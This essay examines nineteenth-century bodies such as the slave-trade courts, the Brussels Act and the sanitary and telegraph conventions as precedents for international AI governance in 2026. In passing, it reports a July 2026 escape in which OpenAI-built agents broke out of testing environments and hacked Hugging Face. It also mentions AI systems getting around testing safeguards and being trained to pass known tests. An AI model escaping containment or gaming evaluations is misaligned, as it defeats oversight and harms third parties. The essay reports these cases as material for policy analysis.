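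Policing on land had reduced Cuba's slave imports before, in the 1840s, when a new captain-general shut the open slave markets in Havana. Imports rose again in the 1850s, when sugar prices increased and officials relaxed their efforts. The treaties and courts were most useful for making such markets harder and more expensive to supply, and for giving Britain a legal basis for pressing the governments that could close them.

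### After release

Some captives died before a court could free them. In the second half of 1838 the British-Portuguese court at Freetown dealt with ten ships, each of which had lost between two and thirty-one people after it was captured. The authorities in Havana and Rio generally refused to let captives land during a case, so Britain eventually stationed ships in both harbours to house the captives.

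At Freetown, released people received a certificate of freedom and could become apprentices in the West Indies, join the army's black regiments or farm a quarter of an acre. They received no compensation and risked being kidnapped by slave traders. Britain did not settle their status as British subjects until 1853.

The several thousand people released in Cuba and Brazil fared much worse. Officials hired them out for one apprenticeship after another, and Palmerston, foreign secretary for much of this period, said they were "virtually slaves". One woman whom the Havana court had freed ended up on a sugar plantation. When she hid her daughter to keep the girl from being sold, the authorities imprisoned the mother, and both got their freedom papers only after the British consul intervened. Britain later moved some of these people to its own colonies and was accused of wanting their labour.

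### From suppression to colonial rule

The navy also took the campaign ashore. In 1840 Captain Joseph Denman landed at Gallinas, south of Freetown, to rescue a woman and her child. He persuaded the local chief to sign a treaty against the slave trade, and together they burned the Spanish slave traders' storehouses. By 1848 Britain had about forty treaties with African chiefs, some of which allowed it to use force in the chiefs' territory.

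Kaufmann and Pape find no sign that Britain fought the slave trade to gain territory. Britain's West African bases were far from its main sea routes and had little commercial value before it acquired Lagos in 1861. But in the 1880s, as European states divided up the continent, some of these bases became possible coaling stations and points of entry to the interior. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) traces a similar change in ideas, in which the fight against the slave trade became a model for "civilisational" intervention elsewhere. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the British campaign that liberal governments should use force sparingly.

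By 1890 the Atlantic trade had ended, and governments turned to the trade in East Africa and the Indian Ocean. Seventeen states, including the Ottoman Empire, Persia, Zanzibar and King Leopold II's Congo state, signed a General Act at Brussels that July. The act created an office at Zanzibar to collect information about suspected ships and another at Brussels to exchange laws and statistics. Warships could search only vessels of less than 500 tons within a defined zone, and the authorities of the country whose flag a ship flew would judge it. The French parliament rejected even this limited right of search, so France ratified the act without it.

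The Brussels Act also restricted the sale of modern firearms and ammunition across most of tropical Africa, because slave raiders used them, but colonial governments could still arm their own troops. The act named colonial administration, fortified stations and railways among the best means of ending the slave trade, so its signatories could present the occupation of Africa as enforcement of the ban. The limits on arms also made it harder for Africans to resist that occupation.

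## Whether these precedents carry over to artificial intelligence

People who propose an international body for artificial intelligence usually have an older one in mind. The favourite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but the river commissions and slave-trade courts of the nineteenth century could serve in the same way. Such a proposal rests on an argument from precedent, which has four premises:

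1. A past body achieved a certain result.
2. A particular feature of that body explains the result.
3. A body for AI has that feature, or governments could give it that feature.
4. No difference between the two cases defeats the comparison.

If all four premises hold, a similar body would probably achieve a similar result for AI. But the conclusion can be doubtful even when each premise looks likely. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is only 41 per cent (0.8⁴). The new body might still succeed for some other reason, but the precedent would not be evidence of that.

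### Remembered successes

It is sometimes doubtful whether the precedents themselves worked. The piers at the mouth of the Danube clearly reduced wrecks, but nobody has shown that the common steering rules reduced collisions. Clean water may have done more than the sanitary conventions to keep cholera out of western Europe.

A *selection effect* arises when the cases people study are not typical. Suppose governments planned 100 international bodies, 60 with a permanent office and 40 without, and half of each group survived. Having an office made no difference to survival, but a historian who studies only the 50 survivors will find that 30 of them had one, and could easily conclude that an office helps a body last.

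The remedy for selection bias is to count the failures too. The planned Congo commission never met, and governments rejected a permanent epidemic commission in 1874 and a permanent maritime commission in 1889. The same bias can also hide successes, since a weapon that armies never adopt leaves no battles for historians to study.

Governments also choose which problems to give international bodies. They gave the technical unions mostly questions on which they expected to agree, so the unions' good record is weak evidence of how they would have managed harder ones.

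The second premise runs into the problem of power. Strong states found many of the bodies, and strong states also tend to get what they want without one. In this invented example, a powerful sponsor raises the chance of success from one in four to three in four, and the body itself does nothing:

| | Problems with a body | Problems without one |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful sponsor | 12 of 16 solved | 3 of 4 solved |
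| No powerful sponsor | 1 of 4 solved | 4 of 16 solved |
| Total | 13 of 20 solved | 7 of 20 solved |

The totals make having governance bodies look nearly twice as effective as having none, but the bodies' apparent success may reflect the power of the states behind them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) raises this doubt about the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which had American support and may have "simply manifested state power in institutional form".

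The most useful cases are those in which a body decided against its strongest member. British judges released slave ships that the Royal Navy had captured, and Prussia had to raise a bridge at Cologne. These setbacks were minor, so they show that rules can restrain a great power a little, but not whether they could do so when more was at stake.

There are also very few cases. Suppose researchers compare three successful bodies on 16 features, none of which affects success and each of which half of all bodies have. On average, two of the 16 will appear in all three successes by coincidence. The cases are not independent either, because governments copy one another's designs. In a modern example from Cihon and his co-authors, the Kyoto Protocol on climate took its targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which had taken them from a convention on air pollution. Even if all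 three had worked, they would have amounted to fewer than three independent tests of that design.

### Nuclear analogies and their critics

Most writing on precedents for AI draws on the nuclear age. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons from it. Critics of the analogy dispute the fourth premise. They object that a nuclear weapon is one kind of weapon, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments have had no shared shock like Hiroshima.

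Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even without close similarity. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts such as deterrence. Old plans for international control of atomic energy make bold ideas for AI easier to discuss, and failed plans serve as warnings.

The first two uses involve no prediction, so they don't depend on the four premises, but a warning drawn from a failed plan depends on them as much as an optimistic lesson does. The usual example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and warns that AI plans that lock in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. That may well be right, but Hatz also lists Cold War tensions, secrecy and American domestic politics among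 the reasons the plan failed, and the warning is weaker if those mattered more.

Her sample probably also favours the analogy, because she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. People who found nothing useful in that history had little reason to write such a work.

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) objects that the book often discusses what "we" should do without explaining why the governments and companies that hold power would do it. The third premise has the same weakness. Governments could give an AI body the Danube commission's power to make binding rules, but six of that commission's seven members were delegating authority over someone else's territory.

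### Who was building what in late 2026

The United Nations has the widest membership. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel presented its first report in Geneva on 6–7 July, at the opening session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments gave priority to building their own capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to meet after that.

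China is building a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Its founding members include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Those aims would suit a bureau better than a commission with binding powers.

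The United States prefers smaller groups and voluntary arrangements. It leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. An executive order that month set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licences. In September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

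Two days earlier, the leaders of Finland and Norway had published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries, still without the United States or China.

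Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed the call and has also proposed a technology stability body. He once chaired the Financial Stability Board, through which national financial authorities coordinate their rules. If he means a similar body for AI, it could make recommendations but could not bind a government that disagreed.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have meanwhile been dealing directly with each other. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports no major breakthroughs. When their leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The American treasury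 secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### Five tasks and their predecessors

A precedent for one part of AI governance may be irrelevant to another. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals into seven models, from building scientific consensus to sharing access to the technology. The five tasks below cover most of what governments were discussing in 2026.

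| Task | Closest historical form | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Common test standards | The Metre Convention's laboratory | Developers can train a model to pass a known test |
| Incident reports | The Dresden sanitary convention of 1893 | Companies usually know first, and a report may help a rival |
| Scientific assessment | The medical debates at the sanitary conferences | Companies hold much of the evidence |
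| Limits on dangerous development | The Rush-Bagot limits on warships | Outsiders cannot easily see what a data centre is computing |
| Enforcement | Slave-trade treaties with a right of search | Nobody can coerce the strongest AI powers |

**Test standards** come closest to a coordination problem. Two national laboratories that run a test the same way can compare results, much as states compared their metal copies of the metre. The International Telecommunication Union, the telegraph union's successor, is already working on how to measure AI systems and held a workshop on testing in Geneva in July. Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

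But an AI system's test results can depend on whether its developer knows the test, while a metal bar's length does not. If laboratories publish an AI test, developers can train for it, and if they keep it secret, other countries have to take the results on trust. The September call also mentions AI systems that got around testing safeguards. Once a model has to pass before anyone can sell it, each government gains by being lenient with its own companies. The task then starts to resemble agreeing on load lines, which took four decades longer than steering rules to reach an international convention.

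Countries that agree to report incidents to each other also need to agree on how they may respond. The Dresden convention paired the duty to report cholera with limits on what neighbours could do in response. The American and Chinese governments have announced a reporting channel but no such limits. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

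ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official texts in which the White House refers to "SI incidents" (for superintelligence, President Trump's preferred term) and the Chinese government refers to "AI incidents". The two terms may mean the same thing, but a channel for reporting incidents needs an agreed definition of what to report.

Nineteenth-century port officials could also find out for themselves that people were ill. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In a case like this, a government may depend on the companies involved to tell it what happened, and a company that reports a failure risks losing customers and damaging its reputation.

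**Scientific assessment** has started well by historical standards, since the UN panel delivered its first report in time for the Geneva meeting. The chairs made no policy recommendations, to keep the evidence separate from politics. The sanitary conferences suggest that such assessment can achieve only so much, since scientific agreement was not always necessary for a treaty, and it was not enough to produce one.

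Doctors studying cholera could collect samples from the sick, but outside researchers studying AI often need data that companies do not release. Critics cited in *International AI Institutions* add that the UN's climate panel, the usual model for an AI panel, followed almost two decades of earlier assessments. The AI panel had no comparable work to build on, and its first report describes the resulting dilemma: governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

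**Limits on dangerous development** have the least encouraging precedents. The successful weapons bans covered use, and the one proposal in 1899 to stop states from developing new weapons failed. The agreement on human involvement in military decisions is also a rule about use. A rival could comply for years and break it as soon as a war began, and even then outsiders might struggle to tell whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

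Rush-Bagot is a more hopeful model because it limited ships that took months to build in plain view. Several works in Hatz's review discuss AI chips as a possible equivalent, since chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. In one of them, a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker argues that if governments prepare in time, they could make verification no harder than verification they have managed before. Other works note that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation, and that anyone can copy a trained model once its developer has released it.

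American limits on chip exports to China, which Washington tightened just before the Shenzhen summit, already use this control over supply, but they bind only one side. In that respect they are closer to the Brussels Act of 1890, which restricted firearms in most of tropical Africa while colonial governments kept arming their own troops.

Enforcement against private traders worked best when governments closed their own markets, as Brazil did to the slave trade after 1850. Governments could likewise keep unsafe AI systems off their markets, and Chesterman stresses how much power they still have over companies, infrastructure and essential supplies. Closing markets would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, because it needs no customers for that. Brazil also acted under military pressure from the Royal Navy, and no country is in a position to coerce the United States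 or China in that way.

### Speed, private control and irreversible harm

The panel's report estimates that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would grow by a factor of between 2.7 and 5.7 in the ten months between the two sessions of the Global Dialogue. Large negotiations take much longer. Cihon and his co-authors compare the 1947 trade talks, in which 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts, with the round that began in 1986, in which 125 parties needed 91 months.

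Steam and the telegraph also advanced faster than diplomats could agree on rules for them. Like the technical unions, an AI body could put details such as tests and reporting forms in service regulations. But that would not help with a disagreement over principle, and the unions' conferences still met only every few years.

Rapid progress also makes cheating more rewarding. At the same rate of doubling, a state that secretly broke a pause in development and went unnoticed for a year would increase the size of the tasks its systems could handle by a factor of 3.3 to 8. On the Great Lakes, a cheater could gain at most a few weeks' head start on one ship.

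Private companies had a large role in some of the older systems. The telegraph union gave cable companies a seat but no vote, and the companies defeated its campaign for lower prices. AI developers now have a larger role. In June 2026 France invited the heads of several AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies. A commission launched in July includes both technology executives and heads of state. Chesterman observes that a few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. A treaty changes those decisions only if each government is willing to turn it into domestic obligations.

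The most serious difference is that some AI accidents might leave no chance to correct the rules. Suppose an activity has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and governments improve its rules only after one happens. Over ten years the chance of an accident is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). After a shipping disaster, governments can still meet and write better rules, but they may not be able to if the accident is an AI system that people can no longer control. Deterrence has the same limit, because a threat to retaliate later is unlikely to deter anyone if the first breach decides the contest.

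People disagree about how likely AI is to cause harm that a society could not recover from. The UN secretary-general named runaway AI among three existential threats in September, while many governments still see AI mainly as a source of growth. If AI accidents turn out to be more like shipwrecks, which societies can recover from, the old practice of revising rules after each failure will work well enough. This cannot be settled from the precedents, because they all come from societies that survived their mistakes.

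### One central institution or many

In 2020, well before most of the present bodies existed, Cihon, Maas and Kemp set out the case for a central institution. They argued that a single body has more political weight. The World Trade Organization (WTO), they note, is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. A single body also makes it easier for countries to take part. A small country can hardly follow all the separate forums. In about six weeks of 2026, a foreign ministry that wanted a say in AI had to follow the G7 in France, the UN dialogue and two other forums in Geneva, the Pax Silica summit in Washington and a conference in Shanghai.

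Their case against a central body is that it is slow to create and hard to change, and that it gives companies one obvious place to lobby. It must also choose between wide membership and strict rules. The Paris climate agreement, for example, imposed few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate. They conclude that the design details matter most, and that locking in a bad central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

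Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence recommend regular renegotiation, agreements whose parts states can join separately, and clauses that expire unless members renew them. Governments had tried all three by 1899. The telegraph union regularly revised its rules, the Hague declarations were separate agreements, and the ban on bombing from balloons lasted five years. The balloon ban shows the weakness of this flexibility, since most of the great powers did not renew it once aircraft had become useful.

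Supporters of a distributed network argue that many bodies can experiment, learn from one another and gradually fit together. The two regional telegraph unions merged their rules, and separate trade agreements eventually grew into the WTO. But the trade agreements took decades to do so, and the maritime states, acting separately, ended up with about 26 systems of buoys. A network also lets states *forum shop*, taking each issue to the body that suits them best. Cihon and his co-authors find that powerful states, above all the United States, do this most successfully.

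They suggested watching whether the various AI bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps. By late 2026 the record was mixed. China and the United States were assembling separate groups, and Washington opposed giving the UN a governing role. But the groups overlap. Kazakhstan helped found the Shanghai organisation, joined Pax Silica and signed the September call. States that belonged to both telegraph unions helped unite them, but those states had valuable traffic between the unions to protect, and Kazakhstan has much less bargaining power.

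Overlap among groups also does little for countries that belong to none. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count of participation in the seven most important AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven wealthy states took part in all of them, and a hundred others took part in none.

### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. A deal between just these two countries would therefore cover about nine tenths of it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. The Concert of Europe modestly supports this argument, since its meetings helped governments judge one another's intentions when they already wanted to avoid war.

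The same figures show why a limit on computing power would be hard to negotiate. A freeze at current levels would preserve an American lead of five to one, and China could object to it much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan. An equal ceiling would require the United States to give up its lead. Britain and the United States could accept nearly equal naval limits on the Great Lakes because their fleets there were already almost evenly matched. Hatz cites a related argument that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other.

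One proposal in her review is meant to create that kind of balance for AI. Under it, rivals could deter each other from seizing a decisive lead by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure needed to do so. This relies on threats rather than trust, as the Concert often did, but it works only if each side notices the other's progress in time and judges it correctly.

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, but two months later he agreed to some minimum ones. So the bargain is possible, at least while it stays vague, but other countries have reason to be wary of it. The great powers of 1815 kept the peace among themselves partly by leaving smaller nations under their neighbours' control. Similarly, two governments that set the rules for AI may care little about the access to technology that most other countries want.

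### Waiting for a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that better summits or principles will change much. In their view, the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspectors with access to its confidential models. They expect rapid progress only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. Their precedents include the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. Chesterman agrees that major changes in global institutions require a crisis, though he names the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action.

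The nineteenth century offers some support for this thesis. The Danube commission followed the Crimean War, and the plague convention of 1897 followed an outbreak in Bombay. But governments founded the telegraph, postal and measurement bodies without a comparable disaster. Those bodies dealt largely with coordination problems, so the thesis may hold for limits on dangerous development but not for common tests. Wilkinson and her co-authors accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas.

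The thesis may also reflect a selection effect. Suppose eight of the ten strictest international regimes followed a crisis. If the same period had 40 crises of similar size, only one in five produced such a regime. The American yellow fever epidemic of 1878 led to a conference in Washington that achieved nothing. The paper also includes a modern disappointment, the disjointed response to COVID-19.

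The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a small test of the thesis that crises lead to binding limits. Within about three months, the Security Council had discussed frontier AI, more than twenty governments had backed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and the United States and China had agreed on an alert channel, but none of this put binding limits on developers. A defender of the thesis can reply that the damage was too small, but the same reply could excuse any crisis that didn't lead to binding limits, unless someone says in advance how large a crisis has to be.

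Wilkinson and her colleagues find that crises produce better rules when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They therefore want governments to prepare in advance by drafting treaties, agreeing on unacceptable risks, giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and developing ways to shut models down. The cholera conventions fit this advice well. After six decades of epidemics, governments signed their first workable convention only months before the disease struck Hamburg in 1892, and they extended its approach to traffic within Europe the following year.
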